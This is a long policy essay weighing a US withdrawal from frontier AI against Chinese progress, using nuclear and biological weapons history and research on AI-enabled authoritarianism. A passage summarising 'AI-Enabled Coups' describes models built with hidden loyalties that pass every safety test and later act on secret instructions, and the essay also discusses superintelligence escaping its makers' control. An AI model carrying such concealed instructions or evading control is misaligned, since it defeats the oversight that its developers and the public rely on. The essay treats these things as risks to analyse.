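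AI Under Heaven argues instead that imitation has made it harder for China to lead. It compares the Chinese laboratories to Soviet engineers who had orders to copy American microchips exactly and so were always a generation behind. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". But some of the imitation is a choice. A former ByteDance researcher said that laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". With no leader to copy, they would have a strong reason to build it. China's progress might then be slow in the first year or two after an American exit and faster later. The American crackdown on distillation could push the laboratories to start building their own infrastructure even if the United States continues frontier development.

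### Where American researchers, money and chips would go

A US ban on frontier AI work would eliminate the jobs of thousands of highly paid specialists. Nobody appears to have studied where they would go, so what follows is inference from their current circumstances.

Few Chinese-born AI researchers in the United States now go home, which Qian attributes to American laboratories offering more compute, frontier work and about eight times the pay. A ban would end the frontier work and weaken the other two attractions. Qian reports that Chinese talent made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Even a small movement could matter, because Chinese laboratories are small. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, so its workforce would double if one in 20 of Anthropic's employees joined it. They would bring unpublished knowledge, such as which approaches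 failed. The shortage of chips, family ties and distrust of the Chinese government would still discourage many researchers from going.

Most would probably prefer a friendly country. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, but a ban on American companies would cover it unless Google sold it. France has Mistral, which develops large models, and surplus nuclear electricity. Neither Britain nor France has nearly enough compute to replace the American laboratories. The Gulf states have less local expertise but plenty of capital and energy, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres with American partners.

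The United States would keep some control over all of this. The Gulf's data centres depend on American chips, which need American export licences. The United States could also forbid its citizens to do frontier work abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and it also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. But controls on computing power tend to move demand elsewhere. As the new rule approached, Moonshot tried harder to rent capacity in Europe.

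If much of the American industry re-formed in London or Abu Dhabi, the withdrawal would be partly in name only. China would again have a leader to follow, so progress would slow less than in the illustration, and China would be less likely to end up alone at the frontier. Whether that leader was a democracy would depend on which country attracted the researchers and the money. To stop progress at the frontier, Washington would have to stop its allies as well as its own companies, which would be close to the joint halt that a withdrawal was supposed to make unnecessary.

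### The models left behind

The last American models would still exist after a withdrawal. If companies kept them running for customers, Chinese laboratories could go on learning from them until they had caught up. If someone leaked or stole the weights, China would reach the American frontier at once. In the illustration, G would fall to zero, saving China seven months at the old American pace and 14 at half that pace. American laboratories losing staff and income might also guard their models less well. The weights do not include the methods and data that produced them, so China would still have to work out how to build the next model, though a model that is good at programming and research can help.

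Governments cannot recall weights once they are public. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), is already available to anyone with enough hardware to run it. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* makes this point about K3. It also distinguishes an open-weight release, which provides the finished model, from an open-source one, which adds the code, training data and recipe. A developer in any country could therefore start from K3's level but would have to rediscover how Moonshot reached it.

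If Chinese laboratories continued to release their best models openly after an American exit, the United States could also become a follower. American companies could use the models, and a later US government that wanted to return to the frontier could learn from them, as China has learned from American models. Beijing might not allow open releases for long. The same piece reports that China's Commerce Ministry was already considering curbs on foreign downloads of Chinese weights in July 2026, while American laboratories were still ahead.

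## What rivals did when one country held back

No country with a lead in AI has ever given it up, so evidence about how a rival would respond must come from other technologies, and the best-documented cases are three weapons programmes. In 1942 Germany largely stopped trying to build an atomic bomb, but the Allies did not know this and carried on. In 1949 the United States considered not building the hydrogen bomb, then built it. In 1969 it renounced biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. Only the renunciation of biological weapons was open and unilateral, as an American withdrawal from AI would be.

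### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than the US armed services had predicted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Navy had expected it in 1965, the Army in 1960 and the Air Force in 1952. Several physicists and officials now wanted to regain the lead by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). The Super would use a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, and because the extra fuel was cheap, its makers could make it almost as powerful as they liked.

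In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, wrote that a hydrogen bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more, and that the commission could not finally settle whether to build one. Their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), had met under J. Robert Oppenheimer at the end of October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed making it.

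They disagreed about what to promise. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American Super would not deter a Soviet one, that the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, and that American restraint would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

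President Truman rejected the committee's advice on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. In his account of the seven-minute meeting, Truman asked his three advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said, "we have no choice."

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas led to the first Soviet hydrogen bombs, later became a dissident, but he still thought American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have failed. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he says Soviet leaders would have seen it as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have gone ahead either way. Eisenhower and Sagdeev note in *Sakharov in His Own Words* that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, than to Oppenheimer,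 which embarrassed many of his admirers.

The dates support Sakharov. He joined a Soviet group working on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's decision, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Soviet interest began even earlier. In October 1945 a London newspaper reported a physicist's remark that much larger bombs were possible, and within days the head of the Soviet secret police had put the subject on a list of questions for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, according to Physics Today. But Sakharov entered the Soviet elite only after a successful test in August 1953, according to sakharov.space, so his view of how the leaders would have reacted in 1949 is an informed guess.

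Sakharov was more hopeful about Soviet restraint. Drell's *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger* quotes Sakharov's last interview, in which he suggested that the Soviet Union stop nuclear tests unilaterally and predicted that Western governments would find it politically necessary to respond. Perhaps he expected voters to press those governments in a way that nobody could have pressed Stalin. The record is mixed. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests from August 1985 to February 1987, but the United States kept testing. He stopped them again in October 1991, and Congress halted American tests the following year.

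### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought Soviet leaders would probably have ignored American restraint, but he argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited. In a preface quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he says that American policy made the arms race substantially faster than American security required. His case depends on the order of the tests, whose yields are measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) and megatons (millions of tons).

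| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | US | Mike | 10 megatons | First true Super, too bulky to use as a weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | US | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | USSR | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion, but not a Super |
| 1 March 1954 | US | Bravo | 15 megatons | Super that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft |
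| 22 November 1955 | USSR | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First true Soviet Super |

*Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) compares Mike, the 1952 US hydrogen bomb test, with the Soviet test of the same kind of design, which came three years later. People who say the Soviet Union was only ten months behind are comparing Mike with Joe 4, an earlier Soviet test. Joe 4 used a lot of fission material to ignite a little fusion fuel, and it was no more powerful than King, a US fission bomb.

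York imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice, kept improving its fission bombs, and started an all-out effort on the Super only after detecting Joe 4. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a Super in November 1955. The United States, helped by much better computers than it had in 1950, would have tested its own between September 1955 and April 1956, at most five months after the Soviet test. York thought the delay would not have mattered, because turning a prototype into an arsenal took years and the United States had more production capacity. It also had a large stock of fission bombs to deter an attack in the meantime.

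York thought it more likely that the first Soviet Super would have come in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. Without Mike, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed or had its fallout to analyse. A 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that this fallout may well have revealed the essential secret of strongly compressing the fusion fuel before it ignited. British scientists later learned the same secret from Soviet fallout. But Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that a chemist absent-mindedly poured his team's samples down the drain. Even without the fallout, Mike proved that the weapon was possible. One AI laboratory's success similarly encourages others to try the same thing.

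York thought there was much less than an even chance of the best outcome, in which American restraint prevented the Super or delayed it for a long time. In the terms used earlier, he put q, the chance that the rival builds anyway, well above a half. He still favoured waiting because he thought it would have done the United States little harm.

Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically, because any president who had held back would have suffered badly at home once the Soviet Union appeared to break through. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but nobody had offered him a better one, which was to propose that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. A ban would have needed no inspectors in the Soviet Union, because the methods that had detected the 1949 atomic test would have detected a hydrogen bomb too. Theoretical work could have continued,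 but neither country could have been sure of having a weapon without testing it. The offer had to come before the first test, and when the science administrator Vannevar Bush pressed for a ban in 1952, it was already too late. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

York's argument supports a pause more than a withdrawal. In his scenario, the United States keeps its weapons laboratories and can start on the Super as soon as its rival makes progress. It also needs to notice that progress in time, which would be harder with AI. A training run leaves no fallout to detect, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. A country could also put a new model to work on its existing chips within days, whereas producing an arsenal of bombs took years.

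The two technologies are alike in that rivals can copy them. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a blogger's commentary on a history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the leaks from American weapons laboratories with those from AI companies, and notes that computing power was a bottleneck in both fields. But the General Advisory Committee knew of no civilian use for the hydrogen bomb, so giving it up would have cost American business nothing. Stopping frontier AI would cost American companies much of their future income and leave the market to Chinese ones.

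A hydrogen bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it, but a superintelligence that its makers had lost control of might harm them without any such decision. If so, the United States has a stronger reason to hold back from AI than it had to hold back from the hydrogen bomb, but it is also more important that China hold back.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, except for defensive research, without asking for anything in return. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, and the army then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972, and the Soviet Union signed that day. The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975 and did not provide for routine inspections.

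Moscow went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be civilian. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, developing weapons from smallpox and from strains of plague and anthrax that antibiotics could not cure. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, describes the programme in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999).

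The American exit probably did not cause this expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives much of the credit to Soviet biologists, especially Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible. Military money also helped rebuild a science that Stalin's favourites had ruined. These motives would have existed whatever Nixon did.

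Alibek writes that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Washington may have encouraged this suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, 22 years after the renunciation, when he visited the old American sites with an official delegation and found them abandoned or in civilian use. Soviet distrust was also convenient for people whose jobs depended on an American threat, so it is hard to tell how much of it was sincere.

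Giving up germ weapons did little to weaken the United States militarily, because their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its ignorance of the Soviet programme did more harm. Until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, American intelligence greatly underestimated the programme, and the United States had little idea what it needed to defend itself against. A country that no longer makes a weapon may also have fewer people who can recognise the signs that someone else is making it.

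Holding back also brought gains. The biologist Matthew Meselson had warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and the United States stopped providing that lesson. More than 180 countries have since joined the convention. When Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, the convention gave other governments a legal basis for demanding that Russia end it. Closing the American factories also removed the risk of an accident in them, but the risk remained in Soviet ones, and in April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

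The Soviet programme continued for more than a decade after the leak, despite the danger to the Soviet Union itself. This is discouraging for AI, because a government that knows a technology could kill its own people may still believe that it can manage the risk. A laboratory could also hide dangerous AI research inside commercial work, as Biopreparat hid weapons work inside a civilian industry. But the huge data centres that frontier training needs today are much harder to disguise than a fermentation plant.

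Nixon gave up little military strength when he renounced germ weapons, because his generals had little use for them. The US would give up far more by leaving frontier AI if superintelligence would be decisive, as opponents of withdrawal assume. It would also lose a source of revenue, which germ weapons never were.

### The German atomic bomb

In this case Germany was the rival that held back. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and by the autumn of 1939 the German army was running a uranium project. Allied physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb. But early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. In June Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a weapon would take years. The work continued on a small scale, aimed mainly at building a reactor, as the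 historian Mark Walker describes in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989).

The United States began the Manhattan Project that summer. Bundy writes that "false fear" of Hitler's intentions had driven Roosevelt's decision to seek a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. By then the project was hard to stop and had other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

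Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he says he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He asked to leave Los Alamos, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. Some of his colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan or because they feared for their careers. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven months after he sailed, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

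His departure changed little, partly because others could do his work and partly because nobody knew why he had left. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, asked him not to discuss his reasons, so his refusal could not start what Glover calls a spiral. An AI researcher who resigns today can publish an explanation the same day. Some people are harder to replace than others. Sakharov turned down invitations to join the Soviet bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he preferred pure science. The project went ahead without him, but once he joined the hydrogen bomb group, he supplied ideas that nobody else there had thought of.

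The United States overestimated Germany's atomic program and so built the bomb sooner than it otherwise would have, and the Soviet Union then copied it. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as the forecasts of the first Soviet bomb show. Outsiders know far more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about German physics, because Chinese companies publish papers and release models. But outsiders know much less about what the Chinese government would do if it saw a chance to lead.

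Germany's decision not to pursue an atomic bomb cannot show how a rival responds to an open renunciation, because the Allies did not know about it for more than two years. Their later conduct is more relevant, because they continued their own bomb project after the German threat that had prompted it disappeared. Chinese laboratories might likewise continue without an American rival, and they would have customers as well as momentum.

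Before the first atomic bomb test, the Los Alamos scientists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, which would have killed them too, and concluded that it could not. Nobody knows how to make a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

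## Would a Chinese lead entrench authoritarian rule?

Warnings about a Chinese lead in AI reflect two fears, that the Communist Party could make its rule inside China permanent and that China could dominate other countries. The Party might entrench itself at home with AI that is good but not the best, which it will probably have whatever the United States does. It would need a large, lasting lead to dominate other countries. An American withdrawal would therefore increase China's power abroad more than the Party's power at home.

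### How AI could keep a regime in power

Rulers depend on soldiers, police, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese army court-martialled him and sent the troops in under other commanders. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A refusal brings down a regime only if enough people join in, so rulers try hard to find the first people who refuse.

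The robot police and soldiers that Aschenbrenner describes would never refuse orders. Software could also do officials' work, and automated factories could keep running through a general strike. Cameras and language models could pick out likely dissenters before they found one another. Replacing an army would take much better robots than exist today, but China already has most of what it needs to watch its whole population.

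Totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), they usually fall because of resistance at home, defeat in war or the death of a leader. The economist Bryan Caplan focuses on the death of the leader in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether these regimes softened by luck or for reasons that will always apply.

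His answer depends on whether freer countries exist. To last, a totalitarian state has to raise successors who believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it must also let those successors learn from abroad, or it will fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith. He most fears any technology that would solve the problem of succession. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that AI could solve it if a regime built its ideology and aims into a system that could run indefinitely.

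In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that an institution run by AI systems could keep the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Computers can store a detailed record of someone's goals and correct errors in it, so the record need never decay. AI systems could pursue those goals, check one another's conduct against the record and replace any copy that had drifted. Backups in many places would protect the system from accidents.

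The claim that AI could keep an institution in power indefinitely depends on developers knowing how to give an AI lasting goals, which nobody yet does. A dictator who tried and failed might leave the system outside anyone's control, including his own. The claim also depends on no outside power being strong enough to overthrow the institution, and a regime that ruled only China would not meet that condition while strong rivals remained. It could still use much weaker AI to survive protests, mutinies and a leader's death, and so last longer than past dictatorships have.

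### Police, protest and facial recognition

The best evidence that AI already helps the Party stay in power is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which linked local unrest in China to government purchases of facial-recognition AI and to the software that the suppliers later produced. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

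Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras to supply it with images. Police forces that had bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of machines replacing people, as the theory predicts.

Finding out whether the AI reduced unrest was harder, because the places that buy it are the ones that expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how many people protest but which the police cannot control. Weather that usually increases protest led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect, so the wealth or technical skill of these places probably does not explain the result.

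The companies also benefited. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. It was three times as likely to start exporting. These police contracts thus funded better AI, which made repression easier.

The study measures unrest over a few years, not the survival of a regime, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. The unrest figures come from GDELT, a database that draws on news reports, so better news censorship could explain some of the apparent fall. Still, the comparison with other departments' AI is hard to explain unless the police systems had some effect.

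*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, above all in years of unrest, but showed no such preference for American AI. The buyers' institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchases. This does not prove that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive would want it anyway.

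### Language models as censors

Older censorship relied on lists of banned words and many human reviewers. A language model can recognise a complaint that avoids every banned word. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) described a collection of 133,000 examples for teaching a model to flag sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from business owners, as well as many mentions of Taiwan. The leak shows that somebody was building such a system but not how well it worked.

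Chatbots also censor their own answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. As people turn to chatbots instead of search engines, a refusal or a misleading answer may keep them from learning that the information exists.

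The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) covers the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. It also describes state support for models that read minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, for which the authorities have had fewer censors. Unlike *AI-tocracy*, this research mostly describes what the state has built or bought. Nobody has yet measured how much language models reduce protest.

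### Could an American programme prevent entrenchment?

If the US stayed at the frontier, the Chinese government would still have tools for surveillance and censorship. Chinese police bought facial recognition from Chinese companies years before the current contest over frontier models, and censors can use language models that anyone can download. American work even seems to have helped in one case. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that users apparently linked to China had been promoting a social media monitoring tool that seemed to run partly on Meta's open Llama model. If American labs withdrew from the frontier, they would at least stop supplying better open models.

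Permanent one-party rule in China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, would be a very great harm. But the case against US withdrawal should count only the extra harm that a Chinese lead would cause, in China or abroad, and leave out any harm that would happen even if the United States did not withdraw.

Even an American superintelligence might not end authoritarian rule in China. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies could gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). The political scientist James Fearon gives reason to doubt this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal, which is far smaller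 than China's, makes an invasion too dangerous. The Kim family has kept both its weapons and its power despite America's enormous advantage.

Competition may work more slowly, through the pressure Caplan describes. While the United States is ahead in AI, the Party has a reason to let its scientists and future leaders study American work, travel and argue. If the United States fell far behind by choice, the Party would lose less by isolating them. Withdrawal could therefore strengthen one-party rule even if the Party never used a superintelligence. The effect is probably modest, because Chinese people could still compare their lives with those in richer and freer countries, and few of them base that comparison on frontier models.

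### When a lead becomes decisive

Mateusz, who worked on the question at Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims. The first is that some AI could in principle give a superpower what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The others are that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, that the country could actually gain it soon enough, and that trying would be its best option even after rivals had reacted. Many arguments for racing defend only the last claim and take the others for granted.

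In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that whether one AI project dominates depends on how long it takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with its lead over the next project. If the transition takes a week and the next project is six months behind, the leader will have a superintelligence before any other project reaches human ability. If it takes thirty years, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will dominate.

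A simple illustration shows why speed matters so much. If capability doubles every d months and one country leads by L months, it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

| Time for capability to double | With a 6-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 17 million times |

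A six-month lead is an ordinary advantage if research ability doubles slowly, but it might make the leader a different kind of power from its rival if doubling is very fast. The table describes only research ability, though, and military strength does not double that quickly, because new weapons still have to be produced and soldiers trained to use them. Fearon thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry, which depends as much on politics as on AI.

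Both countries would face those delays. If each needs two years to turn an idea into weapons, a country six months ahead in research will have its weapons six months before the other. It would have to use those six months to disarm its rival or force it to accept lasting limits, before the rival had the same weapons.

The United States once had a much longer lead in an obviously powerful weapon, when it was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. During that time communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, though the bomb may have deterred it from doing more. The Americans had few bombs at first, had sent most of their soldiers home, and did not want to start another war. A superintelligence might make up for a shortage of weapons and soldiers, but an attack would still depend on whether its owner wanted one.

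### Nuclear weapons against superintelligence

To dominate another nuclear power, a country would have to destroy its rival's weapons before launch or stop them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably do either. For a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The attacker could estimate the probability of success by simulation, but would have no data to check the estimate against.

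The defender could also make the attacker's job harder. It could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If better sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, it could put its missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not go. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon notes that Russia, worried by American missile defences, has already been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo.

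He applies this argument to superintelligence too, and says there are "many, many options, even for a state that does not have AGI". An America that had given up frontier AI but kept its submarines and went on adapting them would therefore still be extremely dangerous to invade, and could resist blackmail on matters it considered vital.

The argument has limits, several of which Fearon acknowledges. He cannot say what would protect a country if an AI could manipulate its leaders and generals into standing down. Any gain in China's ability to strike first would make a crisis more dangerous, even if the strike would probably fail. Hiding bombs in foreign cities would restore deterrence but create a frightening risk of accident or theft. A confident leader may also launch a disarming strike in the false belief that it will work.

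Nuclear deterrence also leaves much of the world unprotected, since most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side that cares more can accept a higher risk of nuclear war. The United States cares more than China does about New York, but probably not about Taiwan. If better AI helped China find and hit American ships and bases in the Pacific, China could win there without threatening American survival. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, might then make terms with Beijing or build their own nuclear weapons.

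China could also gain a lot of influence without fighting. If its companies sold the best AI, other governments would come to depend on them for medicine, administration and police work, and Beijing could threaten to cut off their access. American companies have the same kind of influence today. Such influence falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, though its effect on a small country might be much the same.

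Mateusz argues more generally that a much stronger country often still can't get what it wants. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed to achieve its goals in Iraq. But it overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks and failed later because it could not control the country. Robots and mass surveillance might make an occupation easier. Mateusz also judges success by whether a country could impose its values at an "acceptable moral cost". A government that accepted more bloodshed could do more with the same advantage, so his argument is less reassuring about a ruthless government.

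### Short leads and long ones

Many analysts expect theft and copying to keep any lead in AI brief. Katzke and Futerman note that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its exceptional secrecy. On this view, neither the US nor China could dominate, because the other would catch up in months.

That is a good reply to the claim that the United States must win a race by a few weeks or lose everything. It does not apply to a withdrawal, because leads stay short only when somebody is trying to close them. If the United States ended its programme for good, China's lead would begin when it passed the last American models and would keep growing. With capability doubling every six months, Chinese models would be 16 times as capable as those American models after two years and about 1,000 times as capable after five.

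After withdrawing, the United States could resume frontier AI development by learning from Chinese models, but it would have to rebuild its laboratories and decide to return before its position became hopeless. Withdrawal would therefore give China a long lead, which it probably would not gain if the United States kept competing. It would also largely remove one of the two main reasons to doubt that China could dominate the United States, which is that the United States could copy Chinese advances. The other reason, nuclear weapons, would remain.

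### Would the United States use it better?

The case for a democratic lead is that democracies can expose and stop a government's abuses of power. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the telephone records of nearly everyone in the United States, and newspapers published them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it in its existing form a few weeks later. The government had still spied on its citizens in secret for years, and Snowden had to flee. But in China newspapers could not have published the story, nor could a court have ruled against the Party.

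Elections let Americans replace leaders who misuse AI, and states and companies can resist Washington in court. Allies also provide a check, because American AI depends on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. A president who used AI to bully democratic partners could lose these supplies. Americans, at least, therefore have good reason to expect better treatment from an American superintelligence than from a Chinese one. People in other countries cannot vote in American elections, and their protection would depend on American restraint.

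AI could weaken the institutions that make the difference. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AI might make the state despotic by improving surveillance and control. It might also leave the state unable to govern, if companies and other private groups with powerful AI became more effective and more trusted than public bodies. A democracy could avoid one of these outcomes and still end up with the other.

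Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how the despotic outcome could come about suddenly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three routes:

- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so that nobody is left to refuse.
- The head of an AI company builds hidden loyalties into its models. Military robots that had passed every safety test could later act on the secret instructions.
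- A few insiders keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they can take over.

Established democracies have rarely had coups, partly because a plotter needs many accomplices, and all three routes reduce that number. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors to search those models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical tasks from more than one supplier. That advice conflicts with plans to beat China by gathering American AI into one secret national project, which would put everything a plotter needs in one place.

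Katzke and Futerman go further and question whether any constitution could contain a superintelligence. Republican government limits power by setting institutions against one another, and they doubt that any institution could check whoever held a superintelligence. If they are right, the best available result might be an enlightened despot. They add that building a superintelligence in a secret race would weaken America's claim to be acting for democracy. Fearon likewise argues that it would make little sense to race for AI with godlike powers, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

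### American oversight in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how American institutions handle powerful AI before it reaches that point. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, though officials said they had no plans for either. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, and the dispute continued in the courts.

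In the United States, a private company said no to the military, and a judge protected it when the government tried to punish it for limiting the government's use of AI. No company in China could have refused openly. But the American refusal depended on one company's managers, because no law required the limits they were defending, and a more compliant supplier could take the company's place.

Congress has contributed little. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking it for a binding law, and outside evaluators work inside laboratories only because the laboratories invite them. On this record, the courts and the press are working better than Congress, but they mostly act after something has gone wrong, which would be too late to stop a coup by someone who controlled a superintelligence.

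In the break-even example from the formal models, leaving was safer only if the chance that China would build superintelligence anyway was below 47%. A 10% chance that an American victory would end in a tyranny as harmful as the Chinese one would be alarming, but it would weaken the case against withdrawal only slightly, raising that threshold to 54%. The chance of an American tyranny would have to be about 85% for leaving to be safer even if China were certain to build superintelligence. Withdrawal would lower the risk of an American tyranny without removing it, because American officials could still use the last American models, or Chinese ones, to watch their own citizens.

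### Tyranny compared with extinction

Even someone sure that a Chinese superintelligence would bring authoritarian rule has to decide how bad that is compared with losing control of AI. Under a dictatorship people would still live, work and raise children, and some later generation might free itself, which extinction would make impossible. If Compton was right to prefer even Nazi rule to a risk of extinction, authoritarian dominance should get little weight, and the United States should accept a good deal of Chinese power to avoid a small risk of extinction.

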